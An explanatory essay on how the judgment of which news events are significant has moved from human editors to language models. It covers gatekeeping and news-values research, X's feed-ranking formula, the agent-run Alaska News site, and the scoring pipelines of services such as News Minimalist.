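# Delegating judgments of news significance to language models

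## What makes an event significant, and who used to decide?

A language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce text of its own. People now ask these programs for the news, and news aggregators, social networks and newsrooms use them to sort stories, so the programs increasingly help decide which events reach the public. For most of the twentieth century, editors made that decision. Since at least 1949, researchers have studied how editors made it, and the terms they developed still apply when a program does the choosing.

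Any ranking of events needs a standard, and someone has to choose it. Two editors can rank the same events differently without either making a mistake, because they disagree about what to count. On one day in May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000, and a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at Heritage High School, near Atlanta. An American editor making up the next morning's front page might lead with the storm because 278 people died in it and nobody died in the shooting. Another might lead with the shooting because the massacre at Columbine High School was only a month old and parents wanted to know whether such attacks were spreading.

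According to Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the American television networks covered the school shooting extensively and the storm not at all. They had covered a storm of similar size that hit India about a year earlier, when there was less competing news.

Significance is how much an event matters to the world or to a public. Popularity is how many people read or share the story, and relevance is how much the event matters to a single reader. A new bus timetable, for example, can be highly relevant to one commuter and insignificant to everybody else. Newsworthiness is an editor's judgment that something deserves coverage or prominence, and it can draw on all three.

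### The man at the gate

White (1964), in *The "Gatekeeper"*, a study first published in 1950, followed one editor through a week of such judgments. White took the term "gatekeeper" from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who pictured news as traveling along channels with gates. Gatekeeping means deciding which of many possible items reach an audience. White's "Mr. Gates" was the wire editor of a morning newspaper in an industrial Midwestern city, who chose national and international stories from the dispatches of three news agencies. From February 6 to 13, 1949, he kept every dispatch he rejected. At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he went through the pile and wrote on each dispatch why he had rejected it, if he could remember. He had printed about a tenth of the roughly 12,000 column inches he received that week.

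White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective", and some of Gates's notes support this. Gates wrote "He's too Red" on one story and "Don't care for suicides" on another, and he marked 18 as "B.S." But many of the reasons he gave were less personal. Of the 1,333 that White counted, 640 were lack of space or a late arrival, while 423 dismissed the story as dull, trivial, propaganda or otherwise unfit to print. A story with a good chance of making the front page at half past seven might not be worth the remaining space at eleven.

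The supply of copy mattered too. Across White's thirteen subject categories, each category's share of the incoming copy and its share of the printed space have a correlation coefficient of about 0.96. This coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers, or two rankings, rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no tendency to move together) to +1 (a perfect match). Gates still had preferences (he used 31 percent of the science copy and 8 percent of the crime copy), but overall he printed news in roughly the proportions in which it arrived. The correlation doesn't show whether the agencies steered him or shared his idea of news. Either way, much of the choosing had happened before the candidate pool, the set of items from which he could pick, reached his desk.

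### News values

Journalists who have to define news sometimes answer that they know it when they see it. News values are the criteria behind that instinct, and Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, tried to write them down. They compared the world to a mass of radio stations all broadcasting at once and asked which signals would stop a listener who was turning the dial. Eight factors followed, which they expected to hold in any culture:

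- The event unfolds at the pace of the news medium. A murder fits between two issues of a daily paper; the building of a dam does not, though its inauguration does.
- It is large or intense enough to pass a threshold.
- Its meaning is clear.
- It is culturally close to the audience or has consequences for it.
- It fits what people expect or want to happen.
- Within those limits, it is surprising or rare.
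- It continues a story already in the news.
- It balances the rest of the page or broadcast.

They added four factors that they thought held at least in "the northwestern corner of the world": the event involves elite nations, it involves elite people, people can describe it as the actions of particular individuals, and it is bad. An event gets one point for each of the twelve factors it satisfies, and the higher its total, the more likely it is to become news. An event that is weak on one factor has to make up for it on another. A poor and distant country therefore gets into the paper mostly through its leaders, coups and disasters.

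To test some of this, Galtung and Ruge coded 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in the Congo and Cuba in 1960 and in Cyprus in 1964. The results partly supported them. In news items on the Congo crisis, top Congolese leaders appeared in 47 percent and top Belgian leaders in 15 percent, as one would expect if distant countries need elite actors to make news. But the cuttings contain only what the papers printed. Without a record of the events that editors passed over, they can't show that the twelve factors explain why the printed events were chosen, and Galtung and Ruge themselves wrote that they had hypothesized the factors rather than demonstrated them. They also advised journalists to counteract all twelve. The most famous list of news values therefore began as a description of a distortion, which is a reason for caution about using news values to measure significance.

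Half a century later Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, read 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers of November 2014 and marked which of ten news values each one displayed. They did the same for 25 stories from British news outlets that were among the most shared on Facebook and Twitter that year. Five of the ten values, converted here to percentages, show how editors' choices and popular ones compare:

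| News value | Newspaper lead stories (711) | Most-shared stories (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 62% | 56% |
| Surprise | 49% | 64% |
| Entertainment | 47% | 68% |
| Powerful people and institutions | 30% | 12% |
| Magnitude | 23% | 28% |

Twenty-five stories are too few to support fine comparisons, but the gap over powerful people and institutions is wide. The most popular item on Facebook was a set of pictures of icicles, with 586,250 shares, likes and comments, while an infographic on Palestinian children killed by Israeli forces was among the most tweeted items. The newspaper figures are more awkward for editors, because fewer than a quarter of the lead stories had magnitude, the closest item on the list to significance. Magnitude covers the number of people involved and the potential impact.

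Harcup and O'Neill's revised list contains fifteen news values. One of the additions was "shareability", the likelihood that a story will spread on social media. So popularity had become one of the criteria editors used to judge newsworthiness, even though it is easy enough to define separately from significance.

### In the event or in the newsroom?

Scholars disagree about where newsworthiness comes from. *Delving into the Discourse* (Caple and Bednarek, 2013) surveys the field and finds that some researchers locate news values in events, others in the minds of journalists, and others in the wording of the stories. *Testing the Effects of Relative Newsworthiness on News Selection* (Kim and Lu, 2026) reduces the older argument to two models. In the causal model, an event's properties make journalists likely to cover it. In the functional model, journalists produce newsworthiness when they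 turn an event into an attractive story.

Evidence supports the causal model. Shoemaker (2006), in *News and newsworthiness*, describes a study she and Akiba Cohen carried out in ten countries, including Chile and Jordan. Groups of journalists, public relations workers, and richer and poorer audience members ranked headlines from their local newspapers, and the groups within each country largely agreed. Disaster coverage also fits the model. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analyzed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage of a disaster is strongly related to the number of deaths.

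Yet both studies also show that an event only partly determines the coverage it gets. When Shoemaker and Cohen compared people's rankings with the prominence that the newspapers had given the stories, agreement was much weaker, and in some countries the relationship was negative. Fetzer and Garg found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires get more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Eisensee and Strömberg, who studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, measured a similar pattern in American television news. They estimated that a drought must kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that kills one person, and that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as a comparable one in Eastern Europe.

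Part of the gap comes from newsroom routine. Walter Gieber studied the telegraph editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies in 1956 and, in White's summary, found that they were "passive" and did not examine the incoming wire truly critically. The audience accounts for another part. Harcup and O'Neill review research which found that readers' clicks affected selection at the five largest Dutch newspapers. Owners, advertisers and budgets also influence selection. Stories that cost a lot to pursue are less likely to appear, and well-prepared press releases are more likely to.

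Shoemaker resolves this by treating newsworthiness as a mental judgment and news as a manufactured product, with the first predicting the second only weakly. That fits the evidence better than either model alone, although her participants ranked the headlines months after the event, without the deadlines and rival stories that the editors had faced. Kim and Lu did include rival stories. They had 982 white Americans choose repeatedly among four headlines in an imitation of Apple's news app, and people were more likely to pick a headline when it was more newsworthy than the others on the screen. The study tested what people wanted to read, so it provides little direct evidence about editors. Still, the two Indian storms suggest that editors compare stories in much the same way. If so, an event's newsworthiness can't be fully judged without knowing what else happened that day.

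### How readers could see the ranking

A printed newspaper put the story it considered most important at the top of the front page under the largest headline, and readers learned to interpret the arrangement. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw built a theory on this in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, and compared the answers with the emphasis in the news those voters received. They argued that people learn how much importance to attach to an issue "from the amount of information in a news story and its position". Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people consider important. It works through salience, the prominence of one item relative to others, on a page or in a person's mind.

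Most later comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's have produced correlations of 0.5 or higher. Because newspapers also respond to what worries their readers, a correlation cannot show whether the media influence the public or the public influences the media. Researchers later used experiments to separate the two effects.

Early news websites lost much of the signal of how important editors thought a story was. In *Give online news stories a relative importance rank* (2004), the web developer Adrian Holovaty described reading a crime story on the *Seattle Times* site and being unable to tell how important the editors considered it. He had found it on a section page that seemed to list stories by date and time alone. He proposed that editors score every story's importance from one to ten, so that the site could use the scores to set headline sizes or list the year's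 most important stories. Homepages kept some of the old hierarchy, which researchers can now recover from an archive of homepages. Kim and Lu point out that news apps largely lack this hierarchy.

Holovaty's readers raised objections that apply to any scoring system, human or automatic. Several replied that importance is subjective. One noted that scores become outdated, because the breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia* in February 2003 would have earned the highest mark, leaving nothing higher for the invasion of Iraq the following month. Another pointed out that news agencies had used priority codes, from "Flash" down to "Deferred", since the days of the telegraph. One wished that somebody would "invent AI of some sorts to auto-rank stories".

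### What a language model adds

Decades of front pages are a large record of editors' rankings, and a program can learn from it. In *Modeling “Newsworthiness” for Lead-Generation Across Corpora*, Spangher, Peng and Ferrara (2020) defined newsworthiness as the likelihood that a text would appear on the front page of a major newspaper. They trained several models on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2001 and tested them on later ones. The best model scored a random front-page article higher than a random article from elsewhere in the paper 93 percent of the time. They also tested the models on court opinions, using a former journalist's judgments of which documents deserved a reporter's attention, and the best figure fell to 70 percent.

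The most heavily weighted words help explain the models' success. In one model, "threatens" and "startling" made a front-page prediction more likely, while "Connecticut" made it less likely. In another, "Beijing" and "Vatican" made it less likely. Spangher and colleagues attribute the effect of the place names to the newspaper's layout, since the *Times* often prints local and international news in separate sections. The models had learned this layout as well as the editors' judgment.

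Today's chatbots learn what counts as important less directly. In the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct fragment more probable next time. Even without a list of important events, the model can absorb patterns in how much people write about different kinds of event, and in what terms, along with any imbalances in that writing.

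Next, in post-training, developers use written rules and people's ratings of answers to shape the model's behavior, which can also change what it emphasizes or avoids. A company that builds a product on the model then usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally do not see. An instruction to favor local stories or keep the tone cheerful could reorder the day's news without any change to the model.

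Training also ends at some date, so a model needs help with later events. In web retrieval, software runs a search and adds the resulting pages, or extracts from them, to the text the model works from. The search results then have the same role as Mr. Gates's wire, because a story missing from them has little chance of appearing in the answer.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and the software commonly picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. One different word early in a list can change the rest of it. Answers can also change because search results shift from hour to hour and companies update their models. Anyone who wants to know which story a model ranks as the day's most important therefore has to ask it many times.

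## Where do language models already choose what people hear about?

People can hand over a little of the work of choosing news or nearly all of it. A reporter might let a program flag a promising town meeting but still decide whether to write about it. A news site in Alaska lets a program find a story, write it and often publish it before any editor has read it. Chatbots, morning briefings, social feeds and ranked lists of headlines fall between these two.

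### How many people get news this way

The latest *Digital News Report* from the Reuters Institute (2026), a research center at the University of Oxford, draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, but only 1 percent call AI their main source. Use is highest among the youngest respondents (17 percent, against 5 percent of the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Use isn't rising in Britain and the United States, according to Press Gazette.

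Many of these people don't let the chatbot pick the events. The most common use, which 42 percent of users mentioned, is asking follow-up questions, and people who ask them have usually heard about the event already. Thirty-five percent use a chatbot to get the latest news. Applied to the 10 percent, that is three or four people in every hundred.

More people use AI to look for information in general than to get news. *AI's got news for you*, an article from the British think tank IPPR, reports that 24 percent of people look for information with AI every week. According to Kunova's *What AI agents need from journalism* (2026), ChatGPT handles roughly 2.5 billion queries a day, and fewer than 4 percent of them concern current events, though that could still mean almost 100 million a day. News also turns up in answers to other questions. Someone who asks about an area they might move to may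 get an answer that draws on local reporting, and Kunova cites an analysis in which news publishers accounted for about a third of the citations in AI answers. So the 10 percent figure probably understates how many people receive news that a model selected, even though it overstates how many ask a model for the day's events.

Social feeds reach many more people than chatbots do. In the same survey, 54 percent used social media and video networks for news, compared with 52 percent for television and 51 percent for news organizations' sites and apps, as The Online Citizen reported in *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

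### Leads and ranked lists

The *Midcoast Villager*, a weekly newspaper in Maine, delegates very little judgment to AI. Its reporters use Civic Sunlight, a start-up's database of AI summaries of public meetings, and look further into whatever seems promising. The paper doesn't have enough people to attend meetings in all the towns it covers and, its editor Alex Seitz-Wald told the Columbia Journalism Review, "never will". Over 25 years, the number of journalists in Maine has fallen from 2,600 to just over 700.

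Even here the software narrows the range of stories reporters can choose from. If a summary leaves out an angry exchange about a sewer contract, a reporter who wasn't at the meeting will probably never learn of it. Reporters can go back to the summaries they passed over, and the public can read them for some of the towns. A subscriber who reads only the paper won't see anything about the meetings that didn't lead to a story.

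An aggregator can also delegate the ordering of stories. News Minimalist, for example, has a language model score stories for significance and shows readers the scores. Google has been more cautious with its search engine. The Reuters Institute found that AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above the search results, do not appear for queries about breaking news. Users see a row of links to publishers' articles instead. Searches for background to a news event can still bring up an overview. Software also selects the links in the row, but each publisher's headline remains visible and the reader decides which one to open.

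### Answers and briefings

Someone who asks a chatbot "what happened today?" gives up more control. The program chooses which events to include from its search results, how many, and in what order. Its answer usually includes links, but it doesn't list the events it left out or explain the order. IPPR accuses AI companies of making "invisible editorial choices".

A chatbot's links are of limited help because readers can use them to check the stories it included but not to discover the ones it omitted. Across 27 markets, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. But only 9 percent of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so nearly half of those users say they click through regularly.

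On X, formerly Twitter, people can also bring a chatbot into a public conversation. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 conversations involving Grok, the platform's chatbot, between March and early October 2025. Users often wanted it to sum up breaking news or settle a political argument. One asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". In most of these conversations, Grok chose which facts to present about an event that a person had already picked. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, publishes the chatbot's system prompts, so anyone can read some of the criteria for that choice, though not what the model learned in training. Staff altered the prompts without notice in 2025.

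With a personal briefing, the user doesn't have to ask each time. In September 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, which prepares updates before the user opens the app (Chiang Rai Times, *OpenAI's Introduces ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). Scheduled tasks give the user a little more control. Schwartz set one up and judged it the first AI feature that felt like an assistant (*I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning*, 2026). In August 2026, people without a subscription could have up to three active tasks, each running at most once a day (OpenAI, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*).

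The notes explain how to schedule and share a task, but not how the model picks news for it. The user writes the instruction, so they know part of the standard for choosing stories. "Tell me about new bus routes in Leeds" is fairly specific, while "send me the five most important stories" leaves the model to decide what is important. Omissions are also harder to notice in a daily briefing than in a single answer. If the briefing never mentions the war in Sudan, someone who relies on it has no particular reason to ask about the war.

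### The feed on X

X opens to its "For You" feed by default, so users get a selection without requesting one. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish the feed's ranking code and release updates every month, PPC Land reported.

The documentation that X (2026) published with the code explains the procedure. The software collects recent posts from accounts that the user follows and adds posts from strangers that match the user's past activity. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. For every post that remains, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, spend time on it, report it or react in one of several other ways. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

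score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + wₙ × P(report)

Each w is a weight that X sets, positive for welcome reactions such as likes and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. The software then makes some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score and shows the highest.

The ranking model has the architecture of Grok-1, an early version of the language model behind the chatbot, but it predicts reactions instead of words. Other programs in the system read posts to detect spam, assign categories and enforce rules.

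The January release lacked the weights. Outsiders could read them by early December, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial account by Mick, a user who goes through every release with the help of the chatbot Claude. A like was worth 0.708 points and a tap on "not interested" −55.72. Suppose the model gives a post a 50 percent chance of a like from some user and a 1 percent chance of a "not interested". The like adds 0.354 points and the "not interested" subtracts 0.557, so the post scores below zero on these two terms, although the user is fifty times as likely to like it as to dismiss it. The penalty had been 43.2 points in August. X had therefore made the feed less likely to show people posts that might annoy them, through changes that few users would have known about.

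The formula has no term for significance. A post about a dam failure rises only if the model predicts that the user will react to it. Editors weigh stories against each other from the start, as the two Indian storms suggested. X instead built its model so that it cannot compare candidate posts while scoring them, which keeps a post's score the same whatever else is in the batch. Posts compete only when the software sorts the finished scores.

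In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued in January that X's newly published code was less transparent than it looked. Earlier code had directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts, but any such preference would now be inside a trained model, and X had not published the training data. Wiedemann also argued that a model trained on reactions learns to promote anger, because insults and outrage get quick responses. That was an expert's opinion, not a measurement of the feed. The heavy penalties for "not interested", mutes and reports partly counteract this effect, but an angry post may draw few of them if the software shows it mainly to people who share the anger. On October 20 Musk announced changes that would make the ranking rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.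 The code that Mick read in December still gave points for predicted reactions.

So a programmer can study the formula, but ordinary users see only the ordered posts, without the scores or a list of what the software rejected. Users can limit the feed to accounts they chose by switching to the "Following" tab.

### A news site run by agents

Alaska News, at AlaskaNews.com, delegates the most. Its technology comes from Lee and Lucas Brown, twin brothers and serial entrepreneurs whose ambition is "replacing the traditional newsroom with artificial intelligence" (Schlosser, 2026, *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska*). Much of the coverage comes from an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, which the founders named Walter after the newscaster Walter Cronkite. Walter has produced thousands of articles since the site started earlier in 2026, and the site publishes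 about 20 local items a day, according to Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026).

Chua (2026), a former editor of *The Asian Wall Street Journal*, writes in *Judgment Call* that the site's agents search the web for documents, filings, videos and announcements and turn them into stories. Most stories go online automatically, but people review some first. According to *Alaska News*, a profile by the news-rating website Media Bias Fact Check, the site says its editors edit or review nearly every article, mostly after publication.

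Nat Herz, the executive editor of the *Anchorage Press*, interviewed Walter about its work, and it replied that it looks for signals such as votes, deadlines, spending, changes in the law, safety instructions, conflict and named people. This could be a city editor's checklist, and conflict and named people are familiar news values. But a model's description of its own criteria may not match what it selects, so the site's front page is also worth checking.

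On Monday, September 21, 2026, the "Top story" on Alaska News was the arrest of a man from Kenai on a drug warrant after a traffic stop. Below it was a $27 million federal buyout of 16 flood-prone homes in Juneau, where the city had not yet decided who would pay a quarter of the cost. Next was a $110,693 award to an Anchorage company's subsidiary for a medical coder at a health center in Kansas. The three stories were one, two and three hours old, in that order, so the site may simply have put the newest first, a practice Holovaty complained about in 2004. That would explain why the arrest ranked above the buyout, which is hard to justify by significance. If so, neither a person nor a model had judged the arrest to be the day's most important event, despite the label.

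Readers of Alaska News can see more than most chatbot users. Each article links to its source material, AI-assisted articles are labeled, and any article that an editor has fully reviewed names that editor. Subscribers can also search transcripts of public meetings, which are part of the material considered for stories. The front page doesn't list the documents that Walter read and dropped.

One person can now build something similar as a hobby. Hackaday's *LLM-Generated Newspaper Provides Ultimate In Niche Publications* (2026) describes two newspapers by Rafael Ben-Ari, one about the AI industry and one about old computers, in which agents work as reporters and editors. Ben-Ari can run some of the tasks on small local models to save money.

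### The argument over delegation

Supporters of delegation point first to events that nobody covers. Maine has hundreds, perhaps thousands, of public meetings, far more than its reporters can watch. Chua argues that machine-written stories about such events compete with "a *lack* of stories" rather than with human journalism. *The Asian Wall Street Journal* had about 80 journalists and an average of 24 pages, so Chua let promising ideas go. Chua thinks much of what editors call news judgment was a sensible response to such limits. Mr. Gates's many notes about lack of space partly support this view.

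The cost is low as well. Five people built and operate the platform behind Alaska News, with reader subscriptions and no outside investors.

Supporters also hope that a model will be less sensational than an editor chasing an audience. Media Bias Fact Check found little emotional language in the Alaska News articles it examined. But calm wording doesn't explain why an article about a drug arrest was at the top of the page. Whether a model favors sensational events depends largely on what its operator trained or told it to look for. X's formula favors posts that get reactions, but an operator could instead tell a model to consider how many people an event affects.

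Herz objected mainly to Walter's volume, which he thought was more than any "rational, healthy reader" would want to sort through. Chua accepts that so many stories strain readers' attention and expects other software to deliver each niche story to the right person. That would remove the clutter by adding a second round of automated selection, probably by relevance to the individual reader. A flood story that matters to all of Juneau could then reach only the residents whose past reading suggested an interest in floods.

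Other editors worry about accuracy. The *Juneau Independent* runs a weekly feature, *AI Tries To Write The News*, in which a commercial AI tool writes up local events and the editors mark its inventions in red. In Indianapolis, several newsrooms told Poynter (2026) that they use AI mainly for transcription. Chalkbeat Indiana, which covers education, uses it to transcribe some meetings but still sends people to the key ones, so its journalists decide which meetings are key. Opinion in the trade is divided. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Aimee Rinehart, who manages AI products at the Associated Press, wrote in an internal discussion that many editors "would prefer an AI-written article to a human-written one". Editors who prefer AI's writing could still want to choose the stories themselves.

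Who controls the agent also matters. One of the founders of Alaska News is the spokesman for Alaska's Republican governor, and Herz asked about the founders' motives and politics. Media Bias Fact Check found no consistent slant in the coverage and rated the site "Least Biased". But its examples are articles that the site published, and an outlet can describe both parties evenly and still skip the stories that embarrass one of them. Checking for that would require comparing the articles with the meetings and filings that Walter passed over.

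## How does a model turn a day's events into a ranking?

Services that rank news with a language model usually divide the work into steps, rather than showing the model everything published that day and asking for the top ten stories. They collect articles, group those about the same event, score them, compare the leading ones, drop whatever falls below a cutoff and summarize the rest. Programmers call this a pipeline. Every step involves an editorial choice, though it may look like a technical setting in the code.

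Three small services have published fairly detailed accounts of their pipelines. News Minimalist, which ranks the world's news by significance, was started in 2023 by Vadim, a software engineer in Vancouver. Actually Relevant is a free service that looks for news that matters to humanity, and its developer described the steps in a forum post, *Actuallyrelevant.news*. *news-tldr.com* (Meenan, 2026) explains a site that its developer built mainly for personal use, with code that anyone can copy.

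| | News Minimalist | Actually Relevant | news-tldr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles read | about 30,000 a day | about 500 a day | all new items in its feeds, every hour |
| Where they come from | paid news services and some feeds | more than 80 sources in 5 languages | feeds that Meenan chose |
| First score | significance, 0 to 10 | relevance, 1 to 10 | "impact" |
| Compares stories directly? | no | yes | yes, to arrange the homepage |
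| What gets through | scores above 5.5, in the free feed | about 2 percent | stories from the last 72 hours, most important first |

### Which articles, and how many events?

News Minimalist's 12 languages include Greek, Swedish and Ukrainian but not Bengali, Portuguese or Japanese, which all have many more speakers, even though Vadim describes the 12 as the "most spoken". (The list may be out of date, since one of Vadim's emails in March 2026 included a Portuguese article from a Brazilian newspaper.) The site can still pick up a flood in Bangladesh from an English or Hindi report, but it will miss a dispute that only Bengali papers cover.

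The first version of the site used only English-language sources, and many readers complained about the amount of American news. Adding other languages helps only partly. In January 2025 Vadim, posting as yakhinvadim in the Hacker News forum discussion *Show HN*, wrote that the feed was still "very US-heavy" because outlets in other countries were also writing about Donald Trump.

He also estimated that the software throws out about a third of the articles before scoring: pieces marking anniversaries, weekly round-ups, opinion pieces and machine-written junk. Most of this filtering is sensible, but an opinion piece can itself be news, for instance when a retired general uses one to break with a president.

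By contrast, bignews.day ranks stories by counting front pages. Its *Methods log* names the 112 outlets that count in full, all but seven of them American. The site reads another 256 outlets in 176 countries, but they never count toward a story. Five of the seven foreign outlets, including the BBC and Reuters, qualified because their front pages carried the same stories as American ones during the 2024 election. The site excluded outlets for running different stories, so its method builds in an American view of the news, though readers can see this from the log.

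The next task is to decide which articles describe the same event. Actually Relevant's software converts each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the stories with the most similar numbers. A small model then judges whether they concern the "same specific event", and only one story from each group reaches the site. In news-tldr, a small Gemini model groups batches of articles that share keywords, and a larger one settles the doubtful cases.

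The ranking depends on a hidden choice about how much to count as one event. Suppose a dam breaks, a town evacuates and the minister responsible resigns. If the software treats all this as one event, the resignation may get lost in the flood story, but if it finds three events, the flood can take up three places in a list of ten. News Minimalist also removes events it has already covered, which spares readers repetition but makes it harder for a slowly worsening famine to qualify again.

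### Adding up significance

News Minimalist began with three criteria. Scale is the number of people an event affects, magnitude is how much it changes their lives, and potential is how likely it is to set off further significant events. Vadim included potential as a criterion to distinguish between an 80-year-old dying of cancer and an 80-year-old dying of a new virus called COVID.

Someone then has to decide how much each criterion counts. A simple method is a weighted sum, like X's score for a post:

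significance = w₁ × scale + w₂ × magnitude + w₃ × potential

The scores below are invented. The crash is terrible for a few people, while the banking rule makes a small difference to millions and may lead to other changes.

| | Scale | Magnitude | Potential | Result with equal weights | Result with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus crash | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Banking rule | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

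The banking rule ranks first when the weights are equal, but the crash ranks first when magnitude gets most of the weight. If scale and potential split the remaining weight equally, the order flips when magnitude reaches about 48 percent of the total. A Hacker News user proposed a different formula, which multiplies the number of people affected by the average change in their lives. Using the invented scores for scale and magnitude, this formula gives the crash 9 and the banking rule 21.

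Vadim calls significance "objective" because it concerns how much an event affects humanity as a whole, and uses "subjective" for what matters to one person. But two people who agreed on every score in the table could still choose different weights. When a reader objected that people recognize significance only in hindsight, Vadim agreed and said the aim was a system that gets "90% of the way there".

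A real bus crash led to a similar disagreement. Wikipedia's current events page, which volunteers edit, had listed the crash, which killed two people and injured eleven near Prenzlau, northeast of Berlin. News Minimalist gave it 1.8 out of 10. Vadim cited the entry as typical of the selections that had prompted him to build News Minimalist, and another user complained that Wikipedia's page favored anything with several deaths. The editors had treated deaths as enough to make an event worth recording, while News Minimalist scores events by their effect on all of humanity, which puts almost any road accident near the bottom. A German reader might reasonably want a standard between the two.

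The site now uses seven factors: scale, impact (much the same as magnitude), novelty, potential, legacy, positivity and credibility. Legacy is the likelihood that people will come to regard the event as a turning point. Positivity fits badly with the definition of significance, because being good news doesn't make an event affect more people. Vadim added it to offset the media's preference for bad news.

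Positivity has a weight of only one-twentieth, so on a ten-point scale it can change an article's score by at most half a point before the site rescales the total. But so few articles score highly that half a point matters. Vadim reports that without positivity, the stories above 5 are mostly wars and natural disasters, and that with it there are more scientific discoveries and advances in technology. In an email from early March 2026, an article about brain cells on a chip learning to play the video game *Doom* scored 6.4, while one about the American and Israeli strikes that had killed Iran's supreme leader scored 6.1. The email gives only the final scores, so readers can't tell whether positivity, novelty or something else put the *Doom* article ahead.

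A model may not follow a written definition. An early version of Actually Relevant rated stories out of five. A 4 meant that an event significantly affected more than a billion people, had major implications for international systems or represented important scientific progress. The model gave a 4 to the eviction of Maasai people in Tanzania. A reader pointed out that the article mentioned only "over 70,000" people affected, and that the suggested consequences for land rights around the world were speculative.

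The developer agreed that the rating was too high and said many others were off by at least one grade. He still thought the model was right to look beyond the number of people evicted, because a whole culture was at risk. That's a fair reason to include potential as a criterion, but it is also the easiest criterion to inflate, since almost any event could lead to something larger. The current pipeline instructs the model to "prefer concrete impact over speculation".

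### Who checks the scorer?

Running the best available model on every article is expensive, so News Minimalist uses a large model to score thousands of past stories and trains a smaller, cheaper one to reproduce its scores. In News Minimalist's *Project update + 2 significant news stories*, from about December 2024, Vadim reported that the smaller model matched the larger one's scores 90 percent of the time, up from 67 percent for the previous method, in which a model scored each article instantly.

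The 90 percent measures the smaller model's agreement with the larger one, whose scores Vadim called the "ground truth", and both models could share the same mistaken idea of significance. Meenan's checks have a similar limitation, because other AI models judged how well Gemini performed at each stage of news-tldr. The larger model's training data may also include how some past stories turned out, whereas the smaller model has to score new events without that information. When a reader asked how the site would compare a ceasefire with a genocide that got less attention, Vadim replied that he didn't fully trust ChatGPT to rate historic events it already knew were significant.

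Changing the model can change the ranking even if the criteria stay the same. Vadim first tried GPT-3, which overrated tragic personal stories however he worded the instructions. GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave scores that made much more sense to him. In the summer of 2025 he replaced ChatGPT with Google's Gemini, but the emails still named ChatGPT at the top until he corrected the wording in March 2026. For example, News Minimalist's *India and EU reach a free trade deal*, an issue from early 2026, included the line "ChatGPT read 62284 top news stories".

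### One by one, in pairs or as a list

News Minimalist scores each article separately, much as X's feed does with posts. Vadim said he did this mainly because twenty thousand articles were too many for a model to read at once, and because he didn't want an article's "neighbors" to affect its score. Separate scores also let him compare stories from different months. The feed can be short on a quiet day, whereas a front-page editor always has to choose a lead story.

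When a model scores each story separately, the scores tend to be too high and too close together. In *How to Discern Important Urgent News?*, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate the importance and urgency of articles from 1 to 5. When they grouped the articles by topic, most groups averaged around 3 or 4. The model gave a 5 to both coral bleaching across 93 percent of the Great Barrier Reef and the Queen's first visit to a concentration camp. It gave a 4 to both evidence for the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought for decades, and George Zimmerman's release on $5,000 bail after he allegedly threw a bottle at a girlfriend. Such scores are enough to filter sports results out of a feed, but they don't show which story should lead.

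The question put to the model may have been part of the problem. Vasilyev and Bohannon also sorted articles with smaller programs, and the labels "urgent" and "not urgent" reproduced GPT-3.5's scores much better than "important" and "not important" did. They concluded that the combined score might mainly reflect urgency. Scoring by urgency would favor bail hearings over evidence for a particle.

The order of items in a prompt can also affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested models that grade text with a rubric, a list describing what each score means. The models tended to choose scores at particular positions in the list, regardless of the text. When a prompt asked for several criteria at once, changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores. A developer who asks about scale before magnitude could get a different ranking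 from one who asks about magnitude first. Averaging over a few random orders of the rubric reduced the position bias for most models, but it brought the scores closer to human judgments mainly for models with a strong bias.

Scores can also change even if the prompt stays the same. In 2023, Vadim would rerun an article that had surprised him and get a completely different score, even with the randomness setting at zero.

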